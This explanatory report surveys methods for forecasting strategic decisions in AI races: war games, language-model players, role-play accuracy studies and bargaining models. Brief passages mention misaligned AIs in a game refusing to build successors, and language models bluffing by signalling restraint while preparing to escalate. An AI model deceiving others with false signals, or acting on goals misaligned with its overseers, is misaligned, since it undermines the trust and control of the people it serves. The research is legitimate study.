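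The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, compared notes and wrote up the results. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions. A forecaster could test for this by having other facilitators run the same scenario, or by changing the odds and seeing whether the players decide differently.

The players are another source of error. Those in Intelligence Rising came mostly from the United States and Europe, and none of the in-person games took place in China. Many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, but the facilitators doubt that confidence made a portrayal more accurate. Players usually made the Chinese government at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, but Kokotajlo thought in July 2026 that China's real leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously. The Chinese government's caution in the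 games may therefore reflect who chose to play more than how China's leaders think.

Even with familiar roles, Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. This is a serious weakness because, as Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025), who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game.

### Finding overlooked moves

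Practitioners reply that these exercises are not meant to predict anything. Girven, who works on the Day After exercises at RAND, says the goal is preparedness, which means finding out which decisions, capabilities and plans a government might need. *Intelligence Rising*, from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where much of the game's early development took place, says the designers wanted decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions.

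A game can be useful for this purpose even if it is unrepresentative, because only one group has to think of a move. In one exercise, the misaligned AIs refused to build more powerful successors because they did not expect to be able to control them. In the game with the worried Chinese leaders, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips. This made Taiwan even more important, because a month of its chip production was now larger relative to the remaining stock. A forecaster who had assumed that AIs always want stronger AIs, or that bombing data centres would calm a race, could add these possibilities to a model.

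This is a good reason to run the exercises, but it doesn't support every conclusion people draw from them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say their games made them much more worried about military conflict over AI and more accepting of China winning the race. Those are judgements about what is likely or desirable in the real world, so they need better evidence than finding in a game that a move is possible.

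### Language models in the players' seats

Exercises with people are expensive to repeat, and suitable players are hard to find. Language models can stand in for missing players and play the same scenario thousands of times. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, in which people play open-ended war games with and against characters run by language models. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes an exercise designed to test whether an AI could behave credibly as a state. NATO defence attachés faced the AI as their adversary in an imagined Arctic crisis.

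A simple game makes it easier to test whether language models choose as people do. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the two-player race from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Unsafe development earns a player 1.4 more per round than safe development, whatever the rival does, but a winner who always chose unsafe development then has a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the treatment.

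The table compares six of the seven main models with people. The last two columns show the share of players whose choices most resembled each of the two most common human patterns.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% |
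| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% |

A forecaster who replaced people with a language model would predict a mostly safe race using GPT-5-nano and a mostly unsafe one using a Gemini model. The models' play was also less varied than people's. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven patterns, people used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player used one of two. Running one model a thousand times would therefore estimate that model's behavior precisely, but could miss most of the ways people play.

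GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but its choices follow a different pattern. People's choices depended mainly on the rival's last move, while none of the variables Pham and colleagues measured strongly predicted the model's choices. A model can therefore match the human average and still mislead a forecaster about how a rival would respond to a slowdown.

The average can also obscure a shared rule, because the models played against copies of themselves. If two models both copy their rival's last move after the first round, but one opens safely and the other unsafely, they will have opposite averages. Copies of the first will stay safe for the whole race, and copies of the second will never be safe.

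A model's briefing can reverse how it responds to its position in a race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it was unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Whether the results support a modeller's expectation that trailing labs take more risks would therefore depend on how the prompt describes the executive. That description is a hidden fixed input, much like the briefing for a worried president.

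Some models may not understand the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Pham and colleagues tested in detail, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but it worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its play also changed when the game was presented with a different story. In one version it was never unsafe at any level of risk, while in others with the same rules it was unsafe up to about a third of the time. The stronger models in the table may make fewer such mistakes, but a forecaster should check before treating their moves as strategy.

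Larger simulations allow more realistic behaviour, including bluffing. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 nuclear crises against one another or copies of themselves. They could signal restraint while preparing to escalate. A forecaster could use a similar design for labs A and B, in which A's model announces a pause and then privately decides whether to honour it.

Checking whether the models resemble people is harder in these richer games. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had eight models bargain over Greenland, compared the models with records of past crises but not with people playing the same game. It recommends having policy students or experts play with the same roles and eight possible actions. If the models matched the human players, a forecaster could use models to run many more games, but would still need evidence that the students or experts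 behave like the leaders they represent.

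## How accurate the methods have been

In 1999 New Zealand's government split its remaining state-owned electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private rival, wanted to know how the new competitors would behave, so it had its own executives play the competitors' managers in a series of trading simulations. The executives behaved so differently from how they thought real managers would that Contact ignored the result. The role-play turned out to be right, and Contact was worse off for having ignored it.

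Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) compares forecasts from role-play, game theorists and ordinary judgement. None of the disputes in Green's tests involved AI, but the tests are among the few direct comparisons of ways to predict what an opponent will decide.

### Eight disputes

Green gave forecasters short descriptions of six real disputes, most with the names changed, and a list of possible decisions for each. The forecasters had to pick the one the parties had actually made. Four of the disputes, and most of the student and role-play forecasts for them, came from earlier experiments that J. Scott Armstrong (2001), of the Wharton School, had summarised in *Role Playing*.

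Some forecasters, mostly students, used their own judgement. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, 21 of whom sent forecasts. In the role-plays, each student took one part and then met the other parties to negotiate. For a nurses' pay dispute, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator, who stepped in if the two sides hadn't agreed after half an hour. Each group's decision counted as its forecast, so the players didn't have to predict anything unless they ran out of time.

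Commentators suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) responded by adding three disputes similar to ones that game theorists had tried to forecast. Green also dropped one of the original six because only one side took part in it. The table shows how often each method forecast the decision correctly in the resulting eight disputes.

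| Dispute | Random guess | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players demand 55% of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telecoms company makes a hostile takeover bid | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Manufacturer considers building new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
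| Employee contests the grading of her job | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The averages come from 354 student judgements, 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists and 105 role-plays. The averages surprised people. When Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be, the median answers were 30% for students' judgement, 40% for role-play and 50% for game theorists.

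Role-players' forecasts were more accurate than game theorists' in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally likely to be more accurate in each dispute, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256. Treating the eight disputes as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 40 percentage points for role-play's advantage in accuracy.

Taking the most common decision from several role-plays works better than relying on a single role-play. The most common decision was right in seven of the eight disputes, compared with three for the game theorists' most common forecast. The exception was the artists' protest, where 13 of the 14 groups still chose the real decision or a similar one.

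A forecaster can also turn the results of several role-plays into a probability. J. Scott Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, gives an example from a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting society and its publisher. The forecast chance that they would cancel their contract was 12% from unaided judgement and 42% from role-play. They did cancel it. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Unaided judgement scored 0.77 and role-play 0.34. Role-play gave a useful warning, but its forecast was less accurate than simply saying 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

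### Objections to the tests

The sample was small, at eight disputes, and it wasn't random. Green chose disputes with readily available information and acknowledges that they may happen to be unsuitable for game theory. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to have made the comparison unfair, because role-play forecasts had 49% fewer errors than the game theorists' forecasts in the four disputes the game theorists found easiest and 45% fewer in the four they found hardest.

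For six of the eight disputes, researchers also wrote the list of possible decisions after the dispute was over. Everyone chose from the same list, so this doesn't obviously favour role-play. But it makes the task easier than forecasting an AI dispute, where the forecaster has to write the list before the dispute ends and may leave out what actually happens.

A participant who recognised a dispute could remember the outcome instead of predicting it. Green asked about this and excluded a game theorist who had recognised the artists' protest. One role-player recognised the manufacturer but didn't recall its decision or discuss it with the group. Recognition would be a much bigger problem if the test were repeated with language models, because their training data may include accounts of the disputes that let them recognise the cases despite the changed names.

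The most serious objection is that Green tested how well game theorists forecast rather than how well game theory does. Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem. The game theorists spent an average of about 40 minutes on each dispute in the first study, and there is no evidence that any of them built a formal model. Five economics students rated the game theorists' explanations from 0 to 10 for their use of game theory, and the average was 2.2. Forecasts rated at least 3 were right 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

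The results are therefore good evidence about the quick opinion an official would get from a game theorist, but much weaker evidence about calibrated models such as Gan's, which nobody entered in the test. Still, the game theorists knew that Green was comparing methods and would publish their names, so they had some reason to build a formal model if they thought it would help.

Game theorists replied to the first study in the journal that published it. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), Gary Bolton argued that designing a role-play already requires some knowledge of game theory. A designer does have to decide who the players are and what they can do, as a game theorist would. But this is more a reason to use role-playing and game theory together than an explanation of why game theorists' own forecasts were so poor.

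George Wright, another commentator, thought game theory was better suited to general market behaviour and laboratory games than to one-off conflicts. He suggested that people have relevant experience of conflict but recognise this only once they are immersed in a role. Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that none of the commentators' concerns threatened the main conclusion, and invited supporters of game theory to repeat the study.

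An independent repetition would be valuable because so much of this evidence comes from two people, Green and Armstrong. In a commentary, Armstrong defends the study and argues that its design favoured the game theorists, who were volunteers with a professional interest in doing well. But Armstrong had supplied some of the data and later wrote papers with Green. Armstrong also discloses having assured Green before review, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns.

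The students who played the roles were not much like the people they represented, although Armstrong's *Role Playing* recommends some similarity. Green tried to improve the match in eight of the manufacturer role-plays by giving the chairman's part to "natural leaders" and financial parts to students who were good with numbers. Five of those eight groups were right, as were five of the other nine, but there were too few groups to rule out an effect. A New Zealand student also has more in common with a local union negotiator than with a member of China's leadership.

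The dispute that Green later dropped concerned a drug company's board deciding what to do about one of its products, with nobody playing the consumers. Game theorists were right 84% of the time and role-players 76%, so role-play lost its advantage when nobody played an opponent. RAND's Day After AGI exercises also include only one government. A single dispute is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to apply the 62% figure to exercises of that kind.

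### Thinking alone and using analogies

*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested whether role-play works simply because it makes people see a dispute from the other side. Participants considered how each party would view the situation and then predicted the decision, without acting anything out. Across nine disputes, 27 naval postgraduate students, whom the study counted as experts, were right 31% of the time, and 103 second-year university students were right 33% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Groups of novices who played the roles and interacted were right 60% of the time.

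This casts doubt on forecasts of China's behaviour that someone makes alone by imagining being Xi Jinping. It also bears on adversarial risk analysis, whose inputs come from the same kind of solitary perspective-taking that helped the naval students so little. These tests did not include that method's simulations, so it might do better.

Experts can improve their forecasts without a role-play by using analogies to past events in a more disciplined way. People often settle on the first analogy that supports what they already think. In one case, US regulators approved an oil refinery in Maine based on a comparison with Milford Haven, a British port that had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. A supertanker later ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

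Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, propose a procedure to prevent this:

1. An administrator describes the dispute and, if possible, lists its possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10 and matches its outcome to one on the list.
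5. The administrator applies a fixed rule, such as forecasting the outcome of the most similar case.

The experts don't make the final forecast, because Green and Armstrong think people are better at supplying information than at combining it. For example, an expert who is asked how China would respond to tighter American chip controls might give a rating of 8 to the tightening of December 2024. China responded to that tightening the next day by banning mineral exports, so if no other case had a higher rating, the forecast would be retaliation.

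In the same eight disputes, this procedure was right in 46% of 97 forecasts, while experts using their own judgement were right in 32% of 106. Experts who thought of at least two analogies on their own and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. They did about as well as the role-players, probably at lower cost. But few people have direct experience of anything much like two rival labs agreeing to pause, so the procedure may be least helpful for the most novel AI policies.

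Experts who discussed their analogies with others were no more accurate than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that role-play is more accurate because opponents react to one another, and not just because several people think about the same problem.

### Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Green's game theorists may not have used formal models, but the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used one to make forecasts for decades. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote the model of firms racing to AGI, is a different person.) In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2011) describes the older version. Experts estimate three things about each party to a negotiation: its position on a numerical scale, its potential influence, and its salience, meaning how much priority it gives the issue. The computer then examines every pair of parties. If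 A challenges B's position, A's expected payoff is

(1 − S)W + S[PW + (1 − P)L]

where S is B's salience, which serves as the probability that B resists. P is A's chance of winning if B resists, given the support each side expects from others, and W and L are A's payoffs from winning and losing. With S = 0.5, P = 0.6, W = 1 and L = −1, the expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A challenges B if this is more than A expects to get by leaving B alone.

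The best-known claim about the model is that it is right 90% of the time. This figure comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst who told Science News, in *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, that he had used the model well over a thousand times. A Hoover Institution article quotes him as saying that the CIA made the forecasts before the events happened, which rules out fitting them to known outcomes. Bueno de Mesquita calls the evaluators independent, although Feder worked for an agency that used the model.

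Bueno de Mesquita also admits that what "accurate" means in most of these assessments is less clear than he would like. Green pointed out that in Feder's 1995 evaluation, the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that by a stricter standard in the same evaluation, the model hit the "bull's eye" about 60% of the time and the analysts only half as often, and that the model was right when the two disagreed. If so, the model added precision to what the analysts already knew. The 90% and 60% figures can't be compared with Green's 62%, because the questions and the standards of accuracy were different.

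Outside researchers have tested the model on decisions by the European Union. Thomson and colleagues found in 2006 that it did much less well there than in Feder's evaluation. As part of the same project, Christopher Achen found that a simple average did as well as any of the complex models or better. The average weights each party's position by its influence and salience:

forecast = Σ(position × influence × salience) / Σ(influence × salience)

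In an invented example, three parties are bargaining over how long to postpone an AI law. They want delays of 0, 12 and 24 months, their influence is 30, 50 and 40, and their salience is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying influence by salience gives weights of 15, 40 and 36, and the forecast is the weighted average, a delay of about 15 months. The calculation includes no threats, bluffs or best responses. If it is as accurate as a model that includes them, most of the accuracy comes from the experts' knowledge of who wants what.

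In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita accepts that other models did better in the 2006 test, but says his newer model outperforms them on the same data. This is weaker evidence than a fresh test because he developed the newer model after those results were known. He adds that a model by Schneider and colleagues may do better still. In *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the economist Robin Hanson objects that competitions among a few quantitative models aren't open to a wide range of forecasters. In *IARPA and Open Testing Methods*, also in Cato Unbound that year, Bueno de Mesquita welcomes further evaluation by impartial arbiters.

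The model is meant for negotiations where the parties can pressure each other. Bueno de Mesquita doesn't expect it to work for outcomes that market forces alone decide. He also expects it to work less well when the same parties meet so often that they trade favours across issues. It might therefore be better at predicting the result of a fight in Congress over the wording of a federal AI bill than how fast labs will develop their next models.

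### Testing forecasts about AI policy

A forecaster's record on AI progress may not predict their accuracy about rivals and regulators. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027, they mainly scored predictions about technology. To score a forecast of behaviour, someone has to record a probability in advance for a question such as whether the EU will postpone its rules for high-risk AI or whether OpenAI will use its adjustment clause.

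Recording the probability in advance matters because strategic explanations are easy to find afterwards. A forecaster could attribute the EU's postponement of its rules to lobbying and competition with the United States, but could also have cited the EU's reputation if it had kept to the deadline. Someone who had given postponement a 70% probability would have a Brier score of 0.09, and someone who had given it 10% would have 0.81, though one question isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck.

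If two methods have true accuracies of 62% and 31%, as in Green's studies, each must be tested on about 40 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true accuracies are 60% and 50%, each needs about 390. These figures assume separate sets of independent questions, but questions about AI policy are rarely independent, since a single election or accident can decide many of them at once.

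Green's participants predicted decisions that people had actually made. Policy forecasters also need to estimate what would have happened under policies that nobody adopted, and even a long record of correct predictions about actual decisions wouldn't show that a method can do this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock is known for showing that political experts forecast poorly, but in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), he and Dan Gardner concede that the exercises behind that finding didn't capture experts' ability to make accurate conditional forecasts.

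In the original game between labs A and B, B's managers pause if they are at least two-thirds sure that A is sincere. In the prisoner's dilemma version, they never pause. If they are currently 50% sure, both models predict that B will carry on. If inspectors raised the managers' confidence to 80%, only the first model would predict a pause. Correct forecasts made before the inspectors arrived, however many there were, therefore could not show which model to use in deciding whether to send them.

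Role-play can at least produce a forecast of what B would do both with and without an announcement from A. Suppose organisers run 20 games in which A announces a pause and 20 in which it doesn't, assigning groups at random, and B pauses in 12 of the first set and 4 of the second. They would estimate that the announcement raises the chance of B pausing from 20% to 60%. If A then announced a real pause, they could see what B did, but not what B would have done otherwise. They would also need to know how much B's pause reduces the risk of catastrophe, which depends on the technology, not on decisions made in the game.

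When many governments adopt a policy at different times, forecasters can partly test their predictions by comparing places with and without it. For example, a forecaster could predict how companies would behave in American states with a particular AI law and in similar states without it, and then check the predicted difference against the actual one. Forecasts about a treaty between the United States and China can't be tested this way, because there is no second world without the treaty to use as a comparison.
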